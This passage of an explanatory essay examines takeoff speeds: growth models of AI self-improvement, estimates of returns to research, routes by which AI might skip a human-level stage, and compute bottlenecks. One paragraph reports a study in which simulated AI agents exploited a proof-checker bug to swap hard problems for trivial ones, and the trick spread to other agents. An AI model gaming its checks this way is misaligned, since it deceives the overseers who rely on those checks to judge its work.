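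A system can improve its work without getting better at making improvements. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use an existing distinction between weak self-improvement, where the method of improvement stays the same, and strong self-improvement, where the method also improves. A chatbot that criticises and rewrites its own essay produces a better essay but doesn't get better at criticising essays, and such methods tend to stop helping after a few rounds. For research to keep accelerating, the fourth step has to produce more or better research than it did the last time.

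Loops that involve chips are slower because chips take time to manufacture, but they may be harder to exhaust. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself. The figure is about 65 percent for a loop through better chip technology and 80 percent for one through chip production. Most of the mathematical work covers software, because a software loop could run fastest and so leave the least time between AGI and superintelligence.

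### The standard growth model

The usual model has one equation:

(dS/dt) / S = k × R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a fixed set of chips can do. The left side is the growth rate of S as a proportion of its current level. R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, then by the time software has become twice as efficient, the same team improves it only half as fast in percentage terms. As Ord explains, the equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995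 to model the growth of technology in the whole economy.

The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. While people do the research, efficiency can't keep growing at a steady rate unless the number of researchers keeps growing as well. But if AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, R rises in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises over time if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1, and falls if r is below 1. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but both quantities cross 1 at the same point.)

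Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, which is faster than the first doubling even though it takes more work. If every doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and efficiency in this example becomes infinite after eight months. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

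The next table uses the equation with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes six months. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for 5 doublings (32 times) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 15.5 years | about 510 years |

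At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take about 20 months in total. The model therefore has a singularity, a date by which efficiency passes every finite level. At r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes six months. At r = 0.5, progress continues but becomes extremely slow.

The starting pace matters too, especially over the first year. Eth and Davidson consider a case where software efficiency first doubles in one month, because AI would have added so many researchers at once. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings would take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times as efficient in a bit under a year. They consider this roughly comparable to the yearly progress of leading AI systems when they wrote, including the gains from more and better chips. So a loop too weak to sustain itself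 could still make the human-level stage short, provided that superintelligence needs only a few doublings. With r at 3, the four doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency grew by 28 percent a year, based on a study of many families of algorithms, and that research effort grew by 7 percent a year, based on the growth of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States. These figures give an r of about 4, but Eth and Davidson warn readers to be especially skeptical of the result.

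They put more weight on studies of single fields by Epoch AI. Its central estimates are:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in the use of data) | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems. The computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this decline with the number of researchers in the field and got a 90 percent range for r of 0.8 to 2.4. The true uncertainty is wider, because a count of researchers may be a poor measure of research effort if, for example, the average researcher became better or worse over the decade.

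Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. But the number of chips was growing throughout the period of the data, which may explain some of the progress. Researchers with more computing power can run more experiments and look for algorithms that work only at a larger scale, where nobody has yet found the easy improvements. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips.

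The ends of that range are the top and bottom rows of the first table, where a thousandfold improvement takes either 20 months or about five centuries. The evidence therefore leaves the long-term outcome almost completely open. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a similar conclusion from estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability in those estimates lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below it, and the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect.

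The threshold might also be wrong. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if extra researchers are a poor substitute for the computing power that experiments need, an intelligence explosion with a fixed supply of chips would require such high returns that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one. The paper describes this as fairly implausible.

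Trammell (2026) makes a different objection to the standard model in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In the model's equation, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed, even if each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Yet no number of present-day engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to make a change and test it before they know what to try next. Trammell therefore limits how many researchers can usefully work at once, and better tools can raise this limit. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion may come later, or faster growth may never turn into accelerating growth.

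In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion from software alone, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know, so the switch to AI could immediately raise the limit a great deal. Nobody has measured how quickly it would rise afterwards. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see at what group size the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

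*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which software could have an r below 1 and still be part of an explosion. Research in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates if all of these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, so much of the uncertainty in those trends carries over to its result.

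The standard model also counts only the quantity of AI research, not its quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that if quantity can always make up for quality, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. This seems implausible. The paper's own model therefore includes both efficiency, which determines how much research AI does on the tasks it can already perform, and capability, which determines how many research tasks it can perform. A million copies of a system that can't think of a good experiment may contribute very little, while a system that learns to do so could suddenly make the other copies far more useful. Ord similarly treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent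 whenever that helped more.

### Whether the acceleration can last

The r = 2 example is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises along with the level until the curve becomes vertical. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. Genewein and colleagues cite this objection and add that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before a singularity and produce an S-shaped curve.

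This objection is a strong one against anyone who estimates r from past data and assumes it will stay the same. Suppose r is 2 for five doublings and then drops to 0.5, with no sudden change in the growth rate when it drops. The sixth doubling takes about two months, but the tenth takes more than two years. All ten take about six years, instead of the 20 months they would take if r stayed at 2. Eth and Davidson agree that r must fall eventually. At the physical limit of what software can do on a fixed set of chips, r would be zero, because more research could not improve the software.

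Ord replies that people who use these models don't need the growth to last forever, and he isn't sure that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite. A population of bacteria grows exponentially only until it runs out of food, but the exponential model still describes its early growth accurately. Similarly, a hyperbolic model would be useful if it described AI progress well over a large range of capability, even if AI crossed that range quickly. In the example with the falling r, software is already 32 times as efficient after 17 months.

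It therefore matters how far the limits are above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limits to be close. Humans are probably the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible one. The first such systems will also most likely need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room to make training more efficient. These arguments make a ceiling exactly at human level unlikely, but they don't show that r would stay above 1 for most of the way to the ceiling. Each further improvement could be much harder than the last even while a system is far from its physical limits.

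Thorstad's objection therefore counts strongly against a literal singularity but less against a brief human-level stage, because for the stage to be brief, growth would have to stay fast only from AGI to superintelligence.

### Generation time

Even if r stayed above 1 forever, the standard model would be unrealistic, because in its continuous equation every small improvement in software immediately produces more research. In practice, AI researchers have to finish an improvement and put it to use before it can help them with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, by analogy with population growth and the spread of disease.

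A singularity is much harder to reach if the loop runs in separate turns. Each turn starts from a finite capability and adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after any finite number of turns. To pass every finite level by a particular date, AI would have to complete infinitely many turns by then. This is impossible if every turn takes some minimum time, even a second, no matter how much each turn adds.

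The turns therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. Turns of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on meet the condition, because they all fit into one year. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so AI completes only finitely many of them before any given date. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the turns meet the Zeno condition and the gains add up without limit. Even adding the same amount of capability every turn would be enough if the turns got short quickly enough.

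A 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. It assumes that AI does all the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, the AIs would then run twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Real chip factories can't keep halving the time they need, so the model would fail before then.

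Ord's result also shows that if turns can't become arbitrarily short, growth can be faster than any exponential but can't reach a singularity. In the standard equation, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If this pattern continued, the measure would eventually overtake every exponential, but it would be finite on every date.

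A minimum turn of one month changes the r = 2 example in one of two ways, depending on how much AI can gain per turn. If each turn doubles efficiency, the turns take 6, 4.2 and 3 months and so on, until the seventh, which would take only three weeks without the minimum. From then on, efficiency doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth. If instead a better system arrives every month from the start, and the AI researchers get as much done each month as the equation allows for their number at the start of that month, the gain per turn keeps growing. The table shows software efficiency as a multiple of its starting level. These numbers are also only illustrative.

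| Month | No minimum turn | One-month minimum, each turn doubles efficiency | One-month turns, growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 18 | 68 | 67 | 26 |
| 20 | 1,800 | 270 | 69 |
| 24 | Singularity already passed | 4,300 | 8,900 |
| 26 | Singularity already passed | 17,000 | About 200 million |

Neither version with a minimum turn has a singularity, but they differ enormously by month 26. In the last column, the minimum turn delays the extreme growth by only about half a year. That column assumes that any number of AI researchers can do useful work in the same month, which Trammell doubts. If his limit on parallel work applied, actual growth might be closer to the middle column or slower still.

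Ord thinks it very likely that each turn of the self-improvement loop must take some minimum time. Some loops are already quick. An AI system could rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so the gains would probably run out soon. Designing a better way to train large models takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Eth and Davidson suggest that a more efficient training method could also shorten the training itself. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could finish in a third of the time and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger system. This could shorten turns considerably, but Ord expects some minimum to remain.

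He therefore thinks it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI took over the research, the turns would get shorter and the growth rate would rise. Once the turns couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, and it would level off as the systems approached a limit. The faster-than-exponential phase would be temporary, but it could still take AI much of the way from AGI to superintelligence.

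### A brief stage or an empty one

The human-level stage could be brief without a singularity, or even an r above 1. Ord points out that AI might make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. A stage that would have lasted five years would then last six months.

Whether AI skips a stage depends on the size of each gain, not on how quickly the gains follow one another. In the continuous model, efficiency passes through every value on its way up, so it can't skip a stage even just before a singularity. If gains come in separate turns, AI can skip a stage only when a single turn carries it from below the stage to above it. In the middle column of the table, no turn more than doubles efficiency, so at least one system would fall within any stage that covered more than a doubling. In the last column, the turn between months 25 and 26 makes software about 700 times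 as efficient, which could skip a stage that covered a hundredfold range. Shorter turns would make such jumps less likely if they also brought smaller gains, although people would have less time to respond to each new system.

These models are also a poor guide to whether AI would skip the human-level stage, because they usually start with AI that has already reached human level in at least one field, AI research. A later stage would be easier to skip, such as the one between matching the best individual in every field and outperforming a whole organisation of experts.

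Infrequent releases could also hide a stage from the public. If a company doubled efficiency every month but released a new model only every six months, each release would be 64 times as efficient as the last, with five unreleased systems in between.

Even a very large jump in efficiency might leave AI short of superintelligence. Ord notes that an AI system with unlimited computing power might do no better than before on tasks whose answers can't be scored reliably, because much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. He also shows that a measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. As a system's success rate on a set of tasks rises to 100 percent, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

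## Routes to superintelligence without a human-level stage

Four arguments suggest that AI could skip the human-level stage or pass through it almost unnoticed. They involve a specialised AI researcher, a missing insight, the ease of copying software, and a company that releases nothing until it has built a superintelligence. Only the first depends on recursive self-improvement.

### A system that is good only at AI research

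A system as specialised in AI research as AlphaGo is in Go might be enough to produce a superintelligence:

1. AI research consists of particular tasks, and a system could master them without being able to do most other human work.
2. Such a system would make AI research much faster.
3. Faster AI research would lead to AI that is better at everything, including things the specialist can't do.
4. So superintelligence could arrive before anyone has built an AGI.

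Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a more detailed version, in which the work is divided among separate AI services rather than done by a single brilliant specialist. One service might search for better network designs, for example, while another prepares training data. He reasons that if machines can take over any given set of human tasks, they can eventually take over all the tasks of AI research. This process might produce an AI agent that rewrites itself, but it doesn't need one. Drexler thinks that packing all the research skills into one agent would be harder and would bring no compensating advantage.

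Drexler regards general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, a collection of services that could build a good translator or tax adviser on request would be generally intelligent, even if no single service was. His route therefore avoids an AGI that resembles a person, but it arguably still involves general AI.

DeepMind built a superhuman Go player long before anyone built a superhuman AI researcher, partly because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won. An AI researcher may need weeks and a lot of computing power to learn whether one idea works, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

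Research skill may also be hard to keep narrow. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that AI will become excellent at AI research through a kind of competence that carries over to every other field. This is plausible for a system that works without human help, because it would have to read papers, notice suspicious results and decide what to try next, as a chemist does. If Byrnes is right, the specialist would be close to an AGI, so it would skip little of the human-level stage. But a narrower system might be enough if people chose the questions and it did the rest.

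The most doubtful premise is that faster AI research would soon make AI better at everything else. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies don't have the data to let it practise most things. Programming is an exception because code is text, so the internet contains a huge record of the work itself, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and says an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix a single observed failure.

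Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't help if the relevant data don't exist. He doesn't think simulations would help much either, because AI researchers in a closed data centre couldn't check whether a simulated market was accurate, partly because customers reveal what they want only when they choose between real products. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated AI might achieve higher and higher test scores that mean little outside the laboratory. There is some sign of this in programming. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept on the SWE-bench test.

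A good reply is that people don't need a large data set for every new job. Byrnes points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. If AIs doing AI research discovered a learning method this good, their successor could be deployed with large gaps in its knowledge and fill them on the job. Reed doubts that they could find such a method without testing it on a diverse set of real problems, as evolution did. But evolution shaped human brains on problems like finding food and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later worked out nuclear physics. So the test problems may need to be varied, but they may not need to include the ones the successor will eventually have to solve.

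Reed admits that his case is partly a guess. It is a reason to doubt a sudden leap to superintelligence inside a closed data centre, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system could learn very quickly once people start using it. If the narrow-researcher argument is right, AI skips the human-level stage, because the system that does the research never has to be general. But if Reed is right that its successors would have to learn most of their abilities through use in the real economy, the public would see much of that learning.

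### One missing insight

Software already exceeds people in some ways. Genewein and colleagues note that a language model can take in several books in seconds, has memorised large parts of the internet, and can run as many exact copies. But current models have trouble learning from experience after training, completing very long tasks and planning robustly.

Suppose most of these weaknesses come from a single missing insight. Then the first system to include it would have the general intelligence of a person together with the speed, memory and knowledge of existing models. It might be far above human level from the start, with no human-level AGI before it.

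This argument holds only if a single insight is missing and that insight works well almost immediately. New methods often work poorly at first. If the first version let a model learn from experience only about as well as a forgetful trainee, the result might be an AGI with uneven abilities that improved over several years. Genewein and colleagues also note that the gains in algorithmic efficiency over the past decade came largely from many small changes, and less from breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind current language models. This is only indirect evidence, because reducing the compute needed to train a model is different from giving it an ability it lacks.

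In Byrnes's more radical version, the insight replaces language models instead of completing them. He doesn't expect language models ever to become AGI, by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Humans also invented both farming and computers with the same brain design.

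His best-known claim is a guess that once the new kind of AI showed anything that looked like real progress towards AGI, developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his account, the same gap takes millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. He estimates that closing it would take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both the first system clearly relevant to AGI and the first superintelligence. He also guesses that human-level AI of this kind could learn everything from scratch on something like one gaming computer's graphics chip.

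The estimate leaves out the work done before the new method becomes clearly relevant, which Byrnes expects to be most of the work. Someone could therefore accept the estimate and still expect decades of obscure research before anything dramatic happened. Byrnes himself thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

Byrnes expects the last part of the path to superintelligence to be quick because the new AI wouldn't learn mainly by imitation. Language models became capable quickly by imitating human text, but he thinks this method has a ceiling near existing human knowledge. He compares the new kind of AI to AlphaZero, which learned without examples of human play. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it well past that level takes little more. Developers could then make the system larger and faster, run many copies, and combine what the copies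 had learned.

The comparison with AlphaZero is also where Byrnes's argument looks weakest. AlphaZero had a perfect simulation of its game and could play as many games as it needed. Nobody has a perfect simulation of founding a company, so a system that learns without imitating people might improve only as fast as real-world results arrive. Byrnes could answer that humans learn such things from modest experience, but humans take years to grow up, and he has to assume that software can compress those years into a couple of weeks. The small size of the genome also doesn't show that the remaining research would be easy, because a short program can be extremely hard to find and may take many failed attempts to get working.

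His view of language models is also open to challenge, because in 2026 they produced research-level mathematics, which is more than many people expected imitation to achieve. These results don't refute him, though, since proving a theorem is quite different from running a company for years.

There would be no human-level stage if the passage to superintelligence takes no time, which is the low end of Byrnes's range, and only a brief one if it takes two years. Either way, the passage would probably be hidden from outsiders, because he expects superintelligence to arrive while developers are still testing and exploring, before they have deployed anything. Governments that monitored large data centres might see nothing unusual if the work needed only a few chips. None of this requires recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks the critical part will already be over by the time AI can do excellent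 AI research, so self-improvement would only make a short period slightly shorter.

### Many copies of one AGI

Another argument is that many AGIs together could be superintelligent even if none of them individually exceeds human level. Once a company has trained an AGI, it can run many copies. Large organisations achieve things that no single person could, so a large enough organisation of AGIs should outperform any organisation of people. Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with large groups of experts, so by their standard this organisation would be a superintelligence.

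Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, then round the result down from 11.25. If the company could run 1,000 copies on the day it finished training and used all of this growth to run more copies of the same system, it would have 10,000 after one year, 100,000 after two and 100 million after five.

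Small differences in the growth rate compound into large ones over five years. Even if the company's spending stayed constant, cheaper computing would let it run about four times as many copies each year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a higher estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which the number of AI workers grows about 25-fold a year.

| Yearly growth | Copies after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
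|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (constant spending) | 4,000 | 16,000 | about 1 million |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 25 times | 25,000 | 625,000 | about 10 billion |

The company might use its computing power to train a better system or to run fewer copies faster, rather than to run as many copies as possible. It might also start with far more than 1,000 copies. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used for training could run hundreds of thousands of copies. If each copy needed little enough computing power, the company would be close to the second-year figure in the bottom row on its first day.

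Under the standard of Genewein and colleagues, the superintelligence must match in one year what the experts do in ten. If there are 30,000 experts, they do 300,000 years of work in that decade. To match this in one year, the company would need 300,000 copies that each worked as well and as fast as an expert. If the number of copies grew tenfold each year, it would rise from 1,000 to 300,000 in about two and a half years, even if no copy became more intelligent.

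This calculation holds only if the work can be divided perfectly, which is rare in large projects. If a project consists of ten experiments that take a year each, and each depends on the result of the last, 300,000 copies would need ten years, the same as one copy. Large numbers of copies would also struggle to communicate. There are about 500,000 possible pairs among 1,000 copies and about 5,000 trillion among 100 million, so the copies couldn't all consult each other and would need something like managers and departments. Genewein and colleagues warn that the effort of organising a larger group could quickly reduce the benefit of adding to it.

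Groups of AIs could be much more efficient than groups of people. A new copy of an AI can start with all of the original's memories, so it doesn't need months of training. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would make many layers of management unnecessary. But these advantages don't speed up an experiment that everyone has to wait for.

The similarity of the copies may be a bigger problem. If a skill follows a bell curve, about 3,200 people in a population of 100 million are at least four standard deviations above average at it, but none of 100 million copies of an AGI with average skill would be. The copies could do a vast amount of ordinary work and still all get stuck at the same step of a difficult proof. Copies of an AGI that matched human experts would do much better, so this argument depends heavily on how AGI is defined.

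Similar systems also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy answers a certain kind of question wrongly 20 percent of the time. The majority of 1,000 copies will almost never be wrong if the errors are independent, but asking 1,000 copies is no better than asking one if the errors come from a misconception they all share. The company could train copies in different specialities, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of copies of one language model can gain from such differences.

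In a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on other unsolved problems. But several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. So the group didn't act as a single mind, although fast communication helped a bad method spread as easily as a good one.

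The argument is weakest where it moves from large human organisations, whose members have different talents, to large groups of copies. Genewein and colleagues still find it hard to deny that millions or billions of AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to a superintelligence. That seems right for tasks that many workers can share. It is less clear for problems that need a single very good idea, which matters because their standard for superintelligence covers virtually all tasks.

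If copies of a human-level AGI could together form a superintelligent organisation, the human-level stage would be brief. It would still exist, because every copy is a human-level system and may remain one. The time between the first AGI and the first such organisation would depend mainly on how many copies the company could run, and could be close to zero if the company had enough chips from the start.

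### The straight shot to superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They called it a "straight-shot" laboratory, with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. The reasoning is that ordinary products take up researchers' time and create pressure to release things early, and that a company with enough money from investors can release nothing until it has built a superintelligence.

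The straight shot is a plan about which models the company releases, so even complete success wouldn't show that AI can skip human level. The company would presumably train a series of improving models, and one of them could well be an AGI that it doesn't sell. The human-level stage would then be hidden from the public, and people inside the company might have human-level AI for years.

The plan depends on the company being able and willing to wait, and Sutskever has since become less certain that it should. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he still saw merit in avoiding day-to-day market competition. But he said the company might change course because superintelligence might take a long time and because there is value in people seeing powerful AI at work. He also said he expected a gradual release even under the straight-shot plan. He now described the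 goal as a system that could learn any job quickly, rather than one that could already do every job on release. Such a system would acquire many of its abilities in public, so less of the path to superintelligence would be hidden.

Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, wrote in December 2024 that a straight shot to superintelligence was looking more and more probable because models were improving when developers let them use more computing power to answer a question. He still expected AGI, but thought it would look a lot like a product release, with many further versions and similar products from competitors soon afterwards. The AGI stage would then hardly be hidden, since everyone could use the AGI and it might stay on the market for years, but people might not agree on which release had been the important one.

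### Whether slightly worse systems come first

Paul Christiano gave a general reply to arguments for sudden leaps in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI with some dramatic ability, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. People will use that one because it is valuable, so the world will already have changed a good deal when the better one arrives. Christiano expected world output to double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which people would notice.

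The reply applies to each of the technical routes. A mediocre automated researcher would come before an excellent one, and a clumsy version of the missing insight would come before a good one. A company would run thousands of copies before it ran 100 million. If people used these weaker systems, they would live through something like a human-level stage, even if no single system met the definition of AGI.

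Yudkowsky answered the essay in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agrees that every system has precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the impact. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees haven't got 10 percent of the way to the Moon. The first nuclear reactor produced hardly any power an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, even though it was almost able to sustain one. AlphaGo contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, but it broke the trend in Go performance.

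Christiano's side explains the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for a large effect on the world. An easy improvement could therefore have gone unused for a long time. AI companies are looking for such improvements, so they should find them earlier and in smaller pieces. Yudkowsky replies that evolution can add only a few genes at a time. If so few changes produced so much general ability, he argues, a small change must have a huge effect in some designs for intelligent systems, and AI developers might come across one of these designs too.

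Byrnes considers a related objection, that developers could use the advantages of software, such as speed and copying, to make up for AI's other weaknesses before it reached human level. Progress would then be smooth, since no unused advantages would be left to add at the end. He answers that a smooth takeoff needs some ingredient that takes a long time to improve and that, in the meantime, lets AI do impressive things without becoming superintelligent. He can't think of one for brain-like AI. Real-world practice, which Reed argues is scarce, might be such an ingredient, though Byrnes would expect a good enough learner to need little of it.

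The development of language models since 2021 has looked more like what Christiano described. Companies have released many versions, and many people used the weaker ones before the stronger ones appeared. Yudkowsky had allowed that large transformer models might follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. This record is good evidence about further improvements to language models, but much weaker evidence about a method nobody has discovered.

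Even if slightly worse systems always come first, they may not come much earlier. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI with a dangerous ability might have a precursor that almost had it only two hours before. Progress would still count as continuous, but two hours would be too short for anyone to use the precursor. He also doubts that people would make full use of weaker systems even with more time. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if testing and approval take most of the time. World output could then keep growing at a normal rate while AI improved enormously.

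Christiano's reply is therefore strongest against the possibility that a stage is empty. It rules out a brief stage only if the weaker systems are also around long enough for people to use them. It gives outsiders little reassurance that a stage won't be hidden from them, because a company may find that the most valuable use of a slightly worse system is to build the next one.

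## What could hold progress at an intermediate stage

An AI system that does all the work of AI researchers would still need chips for its experiments, time for training runs, data to learn from and some way to check its results. Companies and governments could also decide to slow it down. In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues list seven such frictions, along with factors that might counter each one, and consider the size of all of them an open question. Some frictions would only lengthen the passage from AGI to superintelligence. Others could hold AI at a particular stage for years, or let some skills advance quickly while others stall.

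### Computing power for experiments

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments rather than for training the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs in 2024. If AI took over the research, the number of researchers might rise a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same. A shortage of computing power would therefore limit progress as soon as AI could do the researchers' work.

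How much it would matter depends on whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other, for example because careful thought about which experiment to run saves running ten. They are complements if neither is much use without the other, like drivers and lorries. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A common formula for total research effort is:

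F = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power and L is the number of researchers, each as a multiple of its starting level. The two halves in the formula give them equal weight. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises if only the number of researchers grows.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
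| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | about 15 | about 300 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is below 1, research effort always has a ceiling, but the ceiling can be very high. At 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers only doubles research effort. At 0.89, the ceiling is so high that AI might well reach superintelligence before hitting it.

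In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. A 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with a rise of about 2.6 percent in research computing per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that the two are strong substitutes.

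Whitfill and Wu then count computing power in a different unit, the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest model. If the price of computing halves while the largest model comes to need ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. In the data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages made up a falling share of spending. A company that spends a growing share of its money on something that is getting relatively more expensive probably can't do without it. With this unit, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean perfect complements.

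The two estimates therefore differ on whether a company needs large experiments or just computing power. The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing over time. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. It wouldn't matter if the true share were different but constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The one for large experiments could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of such experiments in advance.

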